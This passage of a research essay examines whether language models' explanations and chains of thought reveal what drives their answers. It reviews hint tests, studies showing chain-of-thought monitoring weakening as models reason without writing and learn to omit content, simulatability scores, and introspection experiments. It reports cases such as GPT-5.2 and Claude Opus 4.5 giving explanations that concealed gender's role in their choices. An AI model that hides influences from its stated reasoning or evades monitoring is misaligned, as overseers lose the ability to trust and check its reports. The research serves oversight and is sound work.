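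### When the model needs the text

The main objection to this evidence is that it relies on the wrong standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a narrative. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper may not write down why they wanted the product, but they will write down the multiplication, because they couldn't do it otherwise. If a model can't do a task without writing, its writing should show how it does the task.

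METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this with clues of varying difficulty. The researchers collected mathematics problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so the model couldn't simply guess. They then gave the model one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as an email that gave the answer as the solution to a brainteaser plus four.

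To test whether a clue required written reasoning, the researchers made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer. They classified a clue as trivial if that probability was 99 percent or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1 percent or less. The three clues they took from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model tested.

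When the clues required a chain of thought, a model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of 21,272 runs. A second model that was given only the problem and the response could also usually detect whether a clue had played a part, even when the clue was trivial.

This is strong evidence, but it supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. METR counts a text as faithful in a relaxed sense if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step of the reasoning. In one of its invented examples, the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This text passes because it shows all the steps, even though the numbers came from the clue. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models failed often enough to be unreliable even on difficult clues.

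The relaxed standard is reasonable for someone who wants to spot a model working out something it shouldn't, but it meets only part of the official's need. The calculation that 40,000 households at 1,500 euros each cost 60 million would appear, but the text could give the wrong source for the figure of 40,000 and still pass. The minister's promise is the kind of clue METR calls trivial. Using it takes no working out, so there is no reason to expect the text to mention it.

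Later work disputes even the reply's main claim. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a model may need its chain of thought. At three of those levels, intervention experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families found that the chain of thought did not reveal what it should have. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues argue more generally that a model may need its chain of thought to answer and still use information that it doesn't write down.

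The bigger difficulty is that models need written reasoning less and less. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models.

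OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the change. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without written steps, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence for the link between prediction and unwritten reasoning. Since better prediction is one of developers' main goals, the trend will probably continue.

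METR argues that if a model needs to write out its reasoning, the writing will be informative. This can remain true while applying to fewer and fewer tasks. A clue that required written reasoning from a model in 2025 may be trivial for one at the end of 2026, and nothing in the housing advice looks harder than a 40-minute competition problem, although mathematics differs from policy analysis. A model that doesn't need the text may still use it, but METR's argument no longer guarantees this, so someone has to check in each case.

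In March 2026, the evidence suggested that most models would be bad at deliberately leaving things out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) describes tests in which 13 models had to follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. They complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. In the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 5 percent of the time at tasks such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

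This makes deliberate concealment an unlikely explanation for most of the omissions in the older hint tests. The texts are still incomplete, because a model needs no special control to leave out something it never had a reason to write. Later findings also weaken the reassurance. By November, OpenAI's researchers had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this control. UK AISI's December tests, as 凤凰网 reports them, found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting content when explicitly told to, although they still struggled to keep it up over very long texts. The institute gave no figures for ordinary use.

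### When models ignore the hint

A hint test only works if the model follows the hints. METR found that, without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85 percent of the time and kept trying to solve the problem itself. Ignoring hints is good behaviour, but it leaves the tester with few cases in which to check whether the model mentions a hint it used.

Suppose a tester adds a hint to each of 1,000 questions. If a model follows 40 percent of the hints, the tester has 400 justifications to check, but if it follows 2 percent, there are only 20. If 14 of those 20 mention the hint, the true rate of mention could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. Random answer changes can also lower the score. If the model that follows 2 percent of the hints also changes its answer for unrelated reasons in 3 percent of runs, and a third of those changes land on the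 hinted option, the tester will wrongly count ten more cases as influenced by the hint. Even if the model mentioned every hint it followed, it would then score only 20 out of 30.

The remaining cases aren't a random sample either. METR points out that a model may use a clue mainly when the clue is easy, which is also when it least needs to write about it. To address this, METR used a prompt that pushed the Claude models to use clues at least 95 percent of the time. METR admits that the prompt was rather unnatural and might have made the models mention clues more often than they normally would. It also tried prompts designed to make the texts less revealing, and the results held up against these modest efforts.

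A model that is rarely swayed by one kind of influence won't necessarily resist others. It may have learned to ignore a professor's opinion in an exam question because that looks like a test, but still go along with a minister's promise in a long briefing note because that looks like context.

A model that follows planted hints and mentions every one of them could still give badly incomplete explanations, because the tester chose the hints. A perfect score covers only the kinds of hints tested, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key, in the wording used and on questions of that type. The same model could still approve more loans for applicants of one religion without citing religion. Showing that an explanation is complete would require a list of everything that influences the model, and nobody has one. The automated search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* tests more possible influences,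 but only features that a language model thought of after reading 30 cases.

Such tests can still help the ministry if it chooses its own hints. It could vary the minister's promise, the party in government and the order of the two groups competing for the money, and see which changes affect the model's advice without being mentioned in its reasons. It could also give someone the model's explanation and see whether they can predict its advice on new cases, which doesn't require guessing in advance what might influence the model.

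## Does a model's explanation help predict its other answers?

Someone who has read the model's four reasons for a higher ceiling should expect its advice to change if rents were flat, but not if the minister had made no promise. If people make such predictions more accurately with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains information about how the model behaves.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answers on related inputs, usually counterfactuals (changed versions of the original question). Unlike planted-hint tests, prediction tests still work on models that ignore hints. They are also harder to pass with an uninformative explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions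 it. A model could pass that test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which would not help an observer who has already seen the input.

### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. The observer then predicts how the model will answer the changed version, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

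Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. The simple gain is A₁ − A₀. But an observer who is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 points, so the researchers divide by the room for improvement:

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the score is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, which means the observer makes a third fewer errors. A score of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means the observer would do better without them.

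The researchers tested 18 models, from a tiny version of Qwen 3 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, including four of the 18, acted as observers. Each question had two possible answers and came from one of seven datasets. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, personal income and bank marketing. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For the first six, the researchers took the changed questions from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids the impossible patients that automatic editing can produce. Each dataset provided 1,000 pairs of questions, for a total of 7,000.

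Every model's explanations helped observers predict its other answers. Scores ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a score of 34.7 percent. Very small models scored lowest, but above a modest size, more capable models did not clearly score higher. In the Qwen family, the explanation given with the answer helped observers more than the chain of thought did, possibly because the chains of thought were about five times as long and the useful parts were harder to find.

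No explanation could have earned a perfect score, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated this limit for two models. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 percent, while the model's explanations scored 35.6 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap between the explanations' score and a perfect one.

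### When the explanation points the wrong way

For about 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading". The label is a little harsh, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

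One of GPT-5.2's explanations failed to predict its answer to a nearly identical question. In the first version, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Its explanation had not mentioned gender. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this dilemma.

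The moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, at 6.0 percent, and the diabetes questions had the highest, at 42.8 percent. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, which means observers did considerably better without its explanations. Two models tested separately on questions about social stereotypes scored 9.4 and 2.9 percent. These low scores are a bad sign for the fourth reason in the housing case, that tenants have a better claim to the money than first-time buyers.

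On the income questions, misleading explanations were 1.6 times as common when a person's education had changed as when it hadn't, but no more common when race or sex had changed. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the features that matter most to the task. Concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the usual cause of these failures.

### Would anyone's explanation do?

An explanation could help observers predict a model's other answers without revealing anything about that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. Models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5).

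In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, junior position, age and education. For another employee with more education and longer service, the two models made different predictions. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when they used its own explanation and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

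Overall, though, the advantage of a model's own explanations is small compared with the gain from other models' explanations. GPT-5 models scored 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models'. So explanations from models with no access to GPT-5's computation provided nearly nine tenths of the gain, and the share was higher in the other families.

One plausible reason borrowed explanations work so well is that observers without an explanation expected too much change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they predicted a change between 17 and 39 percent of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, that fell to between 12 and 20 percent. Any text that argues for the original answer might have a similar effect.

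The other reason is that a good explanation teaches the reader how to approach the task. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's chain of thought to other models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, and some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. The text had passed on a way of doing the calculation, which isn't the same as information about the model that wrote it.

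An observer may also know the task too well to need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models, as observers, predict the labels another program would give to texts. They balanced the cases so that an observer who always chose the correct label would score 0.5. Observers who knew only the task and the label names still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", a sham explanation that only revealed the hidden name scored higher than every real method.

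NSG partly addresses this problem by subtracting what the observer could predict anyway, but the result still depends on who is predicting. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest observers gained about 5 points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Similarly, a housing economist who can already guess what a sensible model would recommend may learn less from its reasons than a junior official would. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a before-and-after test with people as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive, though they come from a single domain.

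Models' own explanations still beat borrowed ones by a few points. Mayne and colleagues think this may be because models can observe their own reasoning, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that models learned facts about their own habits during training.

### Does the explanation contain enough?

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out much of what determines the answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test for sufficiency, which asks whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. Their method has four steps:

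1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Working from the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers each of those inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

In the housing case, the model would write other briefing notes that fit its four reasons. If it recommended a higher ceiling in response to only some of them, the four reasons would have left out something that affects its recommendation.

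Nguyen and colleagues consider this setting favourable to the model because it chooses the inputs. Even so, they found that explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

They also prove that if a model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, the explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the housing advice depends on both rents and the minister's promise, but the explanation mentions only rents. If the minister promises a higher ceiling in every briefing note, the rent figure determines the advice, but not if the collection also includes notes without the promise. A sufficiency score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

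This result is compatible with the positive one, because explanations that remove a third of an observer's errors are useful even though most of the errors remain.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found a similar gap in a more ordinary office task. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers and named the three of the 18 client features that had influenced them most. To measure how necessary a feature was, the researchers changed it to a very different value and counted how often the recommendation changed. To measure how sufficient it was, they kept that feature, marked the other 17 as unknown and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same.

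In about 58 percent of responses, a feature the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest one it had named, whether measured by necessity or sufficiency. This comparison is strict, since any of 15 unnamed features could outscore the weakest of three named ones. When models rated the risk of prompts with only three or four risky elements, the rates were lower, at 26 percent for necessity and 9 percent for sufficiency. More reasoning also lowered the rate. In the adviser task, GPT-5.4 left out a feature that was more sufficient than one it named in 76 percent of responses without reasoning and in 40 percent at its highest reasoning setting. A briefing note on housing is more like the 18-feature client descriptions than the short risk prompts.

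### "What would have changed your answer?"

An official could also ask the model what would have changed its advice. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied such self-generated counterfactuals in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, where a model edits the input in a way meant to change its answer. They set two requirements. A counterfactual is valid if the model does change its answer when given the edited input in a new conversation, and it is minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the answer.

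Suppose the model replies that it would have kept the ceiling at 30,000 euros if rents had risen by only 5 percent. The reply is valid if the model does keep the ceiling when the ministry asks again with that figure. It isn't minimal if the model would also have kept the ceiling with a rise of 15 percent.

The researchers used small artificial datasets so they could ask each model about every possible input and find exactly where its answer changed. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one, but it changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but on a task about whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42 percent of the full range. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one above that price, it gave the largest house in the dataset,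 with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46 percent of the time. This is like telling the ministry that the model would have opposed a higher ceiling if rents had collapsed and the reserve were empty.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly made edits that were too small. On a task about personal income, average validity fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tasks, only 15 percent of replies gave an exactly minimal counterfactual.

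The chains of thought from one DeepSeek model suggest a reason. In the 30 that the researchers read, the model compared the sizes of different edits well but never tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote as though another model were making the decision. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports a more hopeful trend among ten open models, where each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that changed the model's own answer. But these edits were to film reviews and pairs of sentences, and swapping a few words of praise for criticism is often enough to change the answer for a review. The study also measured how much of the original text survived, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. So larger models may be better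 at writing edits that change their answers without being able to identify the smallest edit that would.

Self-generated counterfactuals are easier to check than most explanations. The official can put the 5 percent figure into a fresh conversation and see whether the model's answer changes.

### From prediction to cause

Even an explanation that predicts perfectly may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Craver's example of a slide rule, which can reproduce human multiplication with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, "but that is not how most ...". Similarly, the explanation "the model raises the ceiling in line with rents" might predict every recommendation even if the model was imitating earlier reforms that happened to follow rents.

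In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and exclude accounts of the model's internal computation.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation claims. If it claims that the advice depends on the rent figure, a tester can check that by changing only that figure. But "I weighed tenants against first-time buyers and found that tenants had the better claim" describes a process, which correct predictions can't confirm because many processes would give the same answers. For most purposes, the official needs only the claim about dependence.

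Prediction tests can even be wrong about which inputs a model relied on when several inputs change at once. Suppose an explanation attributes the model's answer to a person's education, but the model relied on occupation. An observer may still predict correctly whenever the two change together, as they can in the records that Mayne and colleagues used. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that an explanation can omit a hint that influenced the model's answer and still let an observer reproduce that answer.

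### Is changing the input a fair test?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input are unsuited to language models. One objection is that models give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model recommends a higher ceiling in 80 percent of runs, whatever the minister has promised. If the official asks once with the promise and once without it, the two answers will differ 32 percent of the time by chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

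Running each prompt many times solves most of this problem. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's rate shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged only if the rate shifts by at most 15. With 30 responses per version, chance would rarely move an 80 percent rate by more than about 20 points.

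Models are also sensitive to wording, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an output. So when the official deletes the promise, the advice might change only because the wording did. Testers can check for this by rewording the input without changing its meaning. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues worded their income task in 50 ways, and 91.4 percent of the invalid counterfactuals they rechecked stayed invalid under all 50.

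Pawar and colleagues got less reassuring results when they replaced the risky element that a model had ranked first in a prompt. The model's risk rating changed 71 percent of the time when the replacement contrasted with the original, but it also changed 31 percent of the time when the replacement was of the same kind. The element's meaning clearly affects the rating, but a tester who skipped the same-kind replacement would overestimate its effect.

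A third objection is that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models may still predict a review's sentiment after a tester deletes every word that expresses it. In the housing case, deleting the rent figure might not change the advice because the model had already learned roughly what rents are. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, such a result counts against an explanation that credits the deleted words. A tester can learn more by changing the figure than by deleting it. If the model gives the same advice when the note reports that rents fell, the advice doesn't depend on the figure in the note.

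Edited inputs can also be unnatural, which may lead a model to refuse, or contain patterns that it can exploit. One way to avoid these problems is to use real records. *LIBERTy* (2026) instead generates its test texts from a fully specified causal process, with the randomness of the writing model switched off, which gives tight control over how a text differs from its counterfactual.

A small, natural edit is sometimes enough to show what caused a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake. The new names are ordinary and the code works exactly as before, so the result is hard to blame on a strange input.

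### From the average to one explanation

Suppose the company that supplies the ministry's model advertises an NSG of one third. Over 100 questions, accuracy could have risen from 70 to 80 percent because explanations corrected ten predictions and spoiled none. The score would be the same if they had corrected 25 and spoiled 15, and the official could not tell from the average whether the explanation on the desk was one of those 15. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average-case measure may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

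The model's stated confidence gives some indication of how much its explanation will help. Explanations improved predictions by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence in its answer, compared with 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But these figures are also averages, and the models rarely reported low confidence.

An average also applies only to the kinds of question it was measured on. Most of the 7,000 pairs were medical or business questions with two possible answers, and extending the score to free text is an open problem. The housing advice is free text that combines arithmetic, a forecast and a value judgment.

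The ministry would learn more by testing the explanation it has. Karvonen and colleagues use an automated investigator that runs 5 to 15 experiments on a single behaviour for about one or two dollars. The ministry could do something similar by asking its question 30 times with flat rents, 30 times with a smaller reserve and 30 times without the minister's promise. The results would apply to this recommendation, but only to the changes the ministry tried. By then the official would have seen how the model answers and would hardly need the explanation to predict those answers. The explanation would still help the official choose what to vary, but it wouldn't have led them to vary the promise.

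## Do models know why they answered, and can training make them say so?

An explanation might omit the minister's promise because the model contains no information that the promise affected its answer, or because the model contains that information but doesn't include it in the explanation. Training could teach the model to disclose the information if it exists, but otherwise can only teach it to guess better. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for half a century.

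### People get their own reasons wrong too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

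Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, not by observing their own thinking. Their evidence was that people who only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants.

In an experiment on what they called choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

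These people weren't lying. They were confabulating, which means giving a sincere-sounding account that contains invented content.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

Even if they are right, that is a poor reason to believe a model's explanation. If people's reports about their own motives are unreliable, it makes sense to rely less on such reports, whether they come from people or models. Institutions do roughly this when the stakes are high. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, and councils make members with a financial interest leave the room rather than ask them whether the interest would affect their vote. Holding models to the human standard would mean applying the same kind of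 outside check to them.

There are also reasons to ask more of models than of officials. A model's blind spot affects every ministry that uses it, not just one official's cases. The human experiments also mostly involve weak influences that nobody would suspect. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often name the right cause when it is the obvious one. An official who raised the ceiling because of the minister's promise would usually know it, even if they didn't say so.

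### Does a model have inside information about itself?

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact better than an outsider who has the same evidence about its behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson ran this kind of test on people, who did badly. In prediction tests, models' own explanations have a small advantage over borrowed ones, which is weak evidence that models do a little better than people did.

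*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about how it would reply to a hypothetical prompt, for example whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, without writing the reply first. They trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. If the first model's predictions relied only on patterns in its behaviour, the second should have done just as well, but the first did better. It also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers changed its behaviour. However, self-prediction worked only on simple tasks, and the skill did not carry over to tasks unlike those in training.

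In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) object that the models needed special training to show the effect, and that the comparison didn't control for how similar the two models were. The second model may have failed because it was a different kind of model. When they compared very similar models, they found no sign that a model's statements about grammar matched its own word probabilities better than they matched the other model's.

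A more basic limit is that a model can predict its answer without knowing what caused it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model in *Looking Inward* may just run the hypothetical prompt internally and read off the result, which would tell it what it would recommend but not why. In principle it could then work out the reason by predicting its advice without the minister's promise, but the DeepSeek model asked to find the smallest change that would alter its answer never seemed to test changes this way.

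An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing whether models know their reasons. They trained models to choose between options, such as two condominiums, using a randomly generated weight for each feature. The models could then report those weights accurately, and they could not have guessed them from common sense. As Singh and colleagues note, however, the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing how they were making a particular decision.

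### Planting a thought

Another way to test for privileged access is to put something inside a model that no reader of the conversation could see, and then ask the model about it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The procedure, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
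2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so in some trials.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Count a success only if the model says yes, names bread, and reports noticing something before it has written the word.

Without the last condition, a model could pass by reading its own output. It might start talking about bread because of the injection, notice this, and infer that someone had tampered with it.

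Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and location. The commercial Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and the injections didn't make the models say yes.

When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", one response showed its influence while denying it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful reports may contain invented details. When a model wrote that an injected thought felt "overly intense", Lindsey could confirm the injection and its subject, but not that anything in the model corresponded to the intensity.

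Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model did better than most people with the wrong photograph, because its answer depended on its earlier activations, but tampering with those activations made its account wrong.

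### What the follow-ups found

Two studies repeated the injection test on models whose weights anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts and studied how the ability arises.

| Model | Study | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
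|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The "up to" figures are for the best place to inject, which differed between the two columns for Qwen. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. Still, the basic effect has appeared in models from several developers.

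Noticing an injection and naming the injected concept turned out to be quite different abilities. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words. If it had partly perceived the concept, they should have been close to the right answer, such as "ocean" for "lightning" or "snow". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen noticed it almost as often, but mentioned the right concept much less if the injection had been in the later layers. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then comes up with the content by other means, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

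A good part of this apparent detection could be a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At many injection locations, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better locations, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 percent of the time, and it agreed 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

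Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary injection test, often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues argue that a general sensitivity to anything odd would produce the same results, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection.

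They found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the words of the input predicted the labels about as well, so the models may not have needed any information about their own activations.

The minister's promise is in the prompt, so an official at the ministry wouldn't care much whether the model confused an odd prompt with odd activations. The official needs the model to name what influenced it, which the models did badly. A report that something had swayed the advice would be a useful warning, but one that named rents only because they are the default guess in housing policy, as "apple" was in the experiment, would be worse than no report.

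Macar and colleagues give some reason to expect improvement. Before post-training, the Gemma model claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of responses and train it to favor the better one. Later training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts, and detection rose sixfold when the researchers suppressed the pattern of activations behind refusals. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without adding false alarms. Models may therefore have more information about themselves than they normally report, at least about injections.

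### Training without an answer key

Training a model to explain itself requires examples of correct explanations, which nobody has. Researchers use stand-ins instead, and their choice of stand-in determines what the model learns to report.

Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the results of experiments on itself. In one task, they compared Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: B", then trained a copy of the model to predict whether and how the hint changed the answer. Before training, it predicted the outcome exactly in 8.9 percent of cases. It predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the hint changed the answer in roughly half. Training raised the share of exact predictions to 83.4 percent, while a Llama model with the same training reached only 58.1 percent. In a harder task, the model had to predict what would happen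 if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different input, and training raised its score from 5 to 64 percent.

These large gains held for test cases that weren't in the training data. But the training changes the copy, so strictly speaking the copy learns to describe the original model, not itself. A third task, describing what kinds of input activate an internal feature, also raises doubts about how far this counts as self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features, and Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 77.0 on the same features. Similar activations seem to be what helps. Li and colleagues say that such descriptions need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

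A simpler stand-in is the importance of each word in the input. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out one word at a time to find which one most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They trained models to name that word, and counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model judging the sentiment of short posts, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14.0 to 25.5 percent. Even the training examples met this test only about 30 percent of the time, presumably because most posts contain more than one clue.

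The skill carried over to other classification tasks, with gains of 7.2 and 4.4 points, but only when the model had learned to list important words. Models that had learned to blank out or replace words in the text didn't improve reliably on new tasks. The skill transferred more between styles of explanation, so a model trained to list important words also got better at editing the text to change its answer.

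*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of the input that mattered for a model's answer with those that mattered for its explanation. Preference training brought the two closer, and the improvement carried over to other domains. Ordinary training on the same examples had much less effect.

Word importance is very different from the four reasons for a higher housing ceiling. "Rents" may be the most important word in the ministry's question, but the official can't tell from that whether the advice depends on rents having risen.

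### Rewarding disclosure

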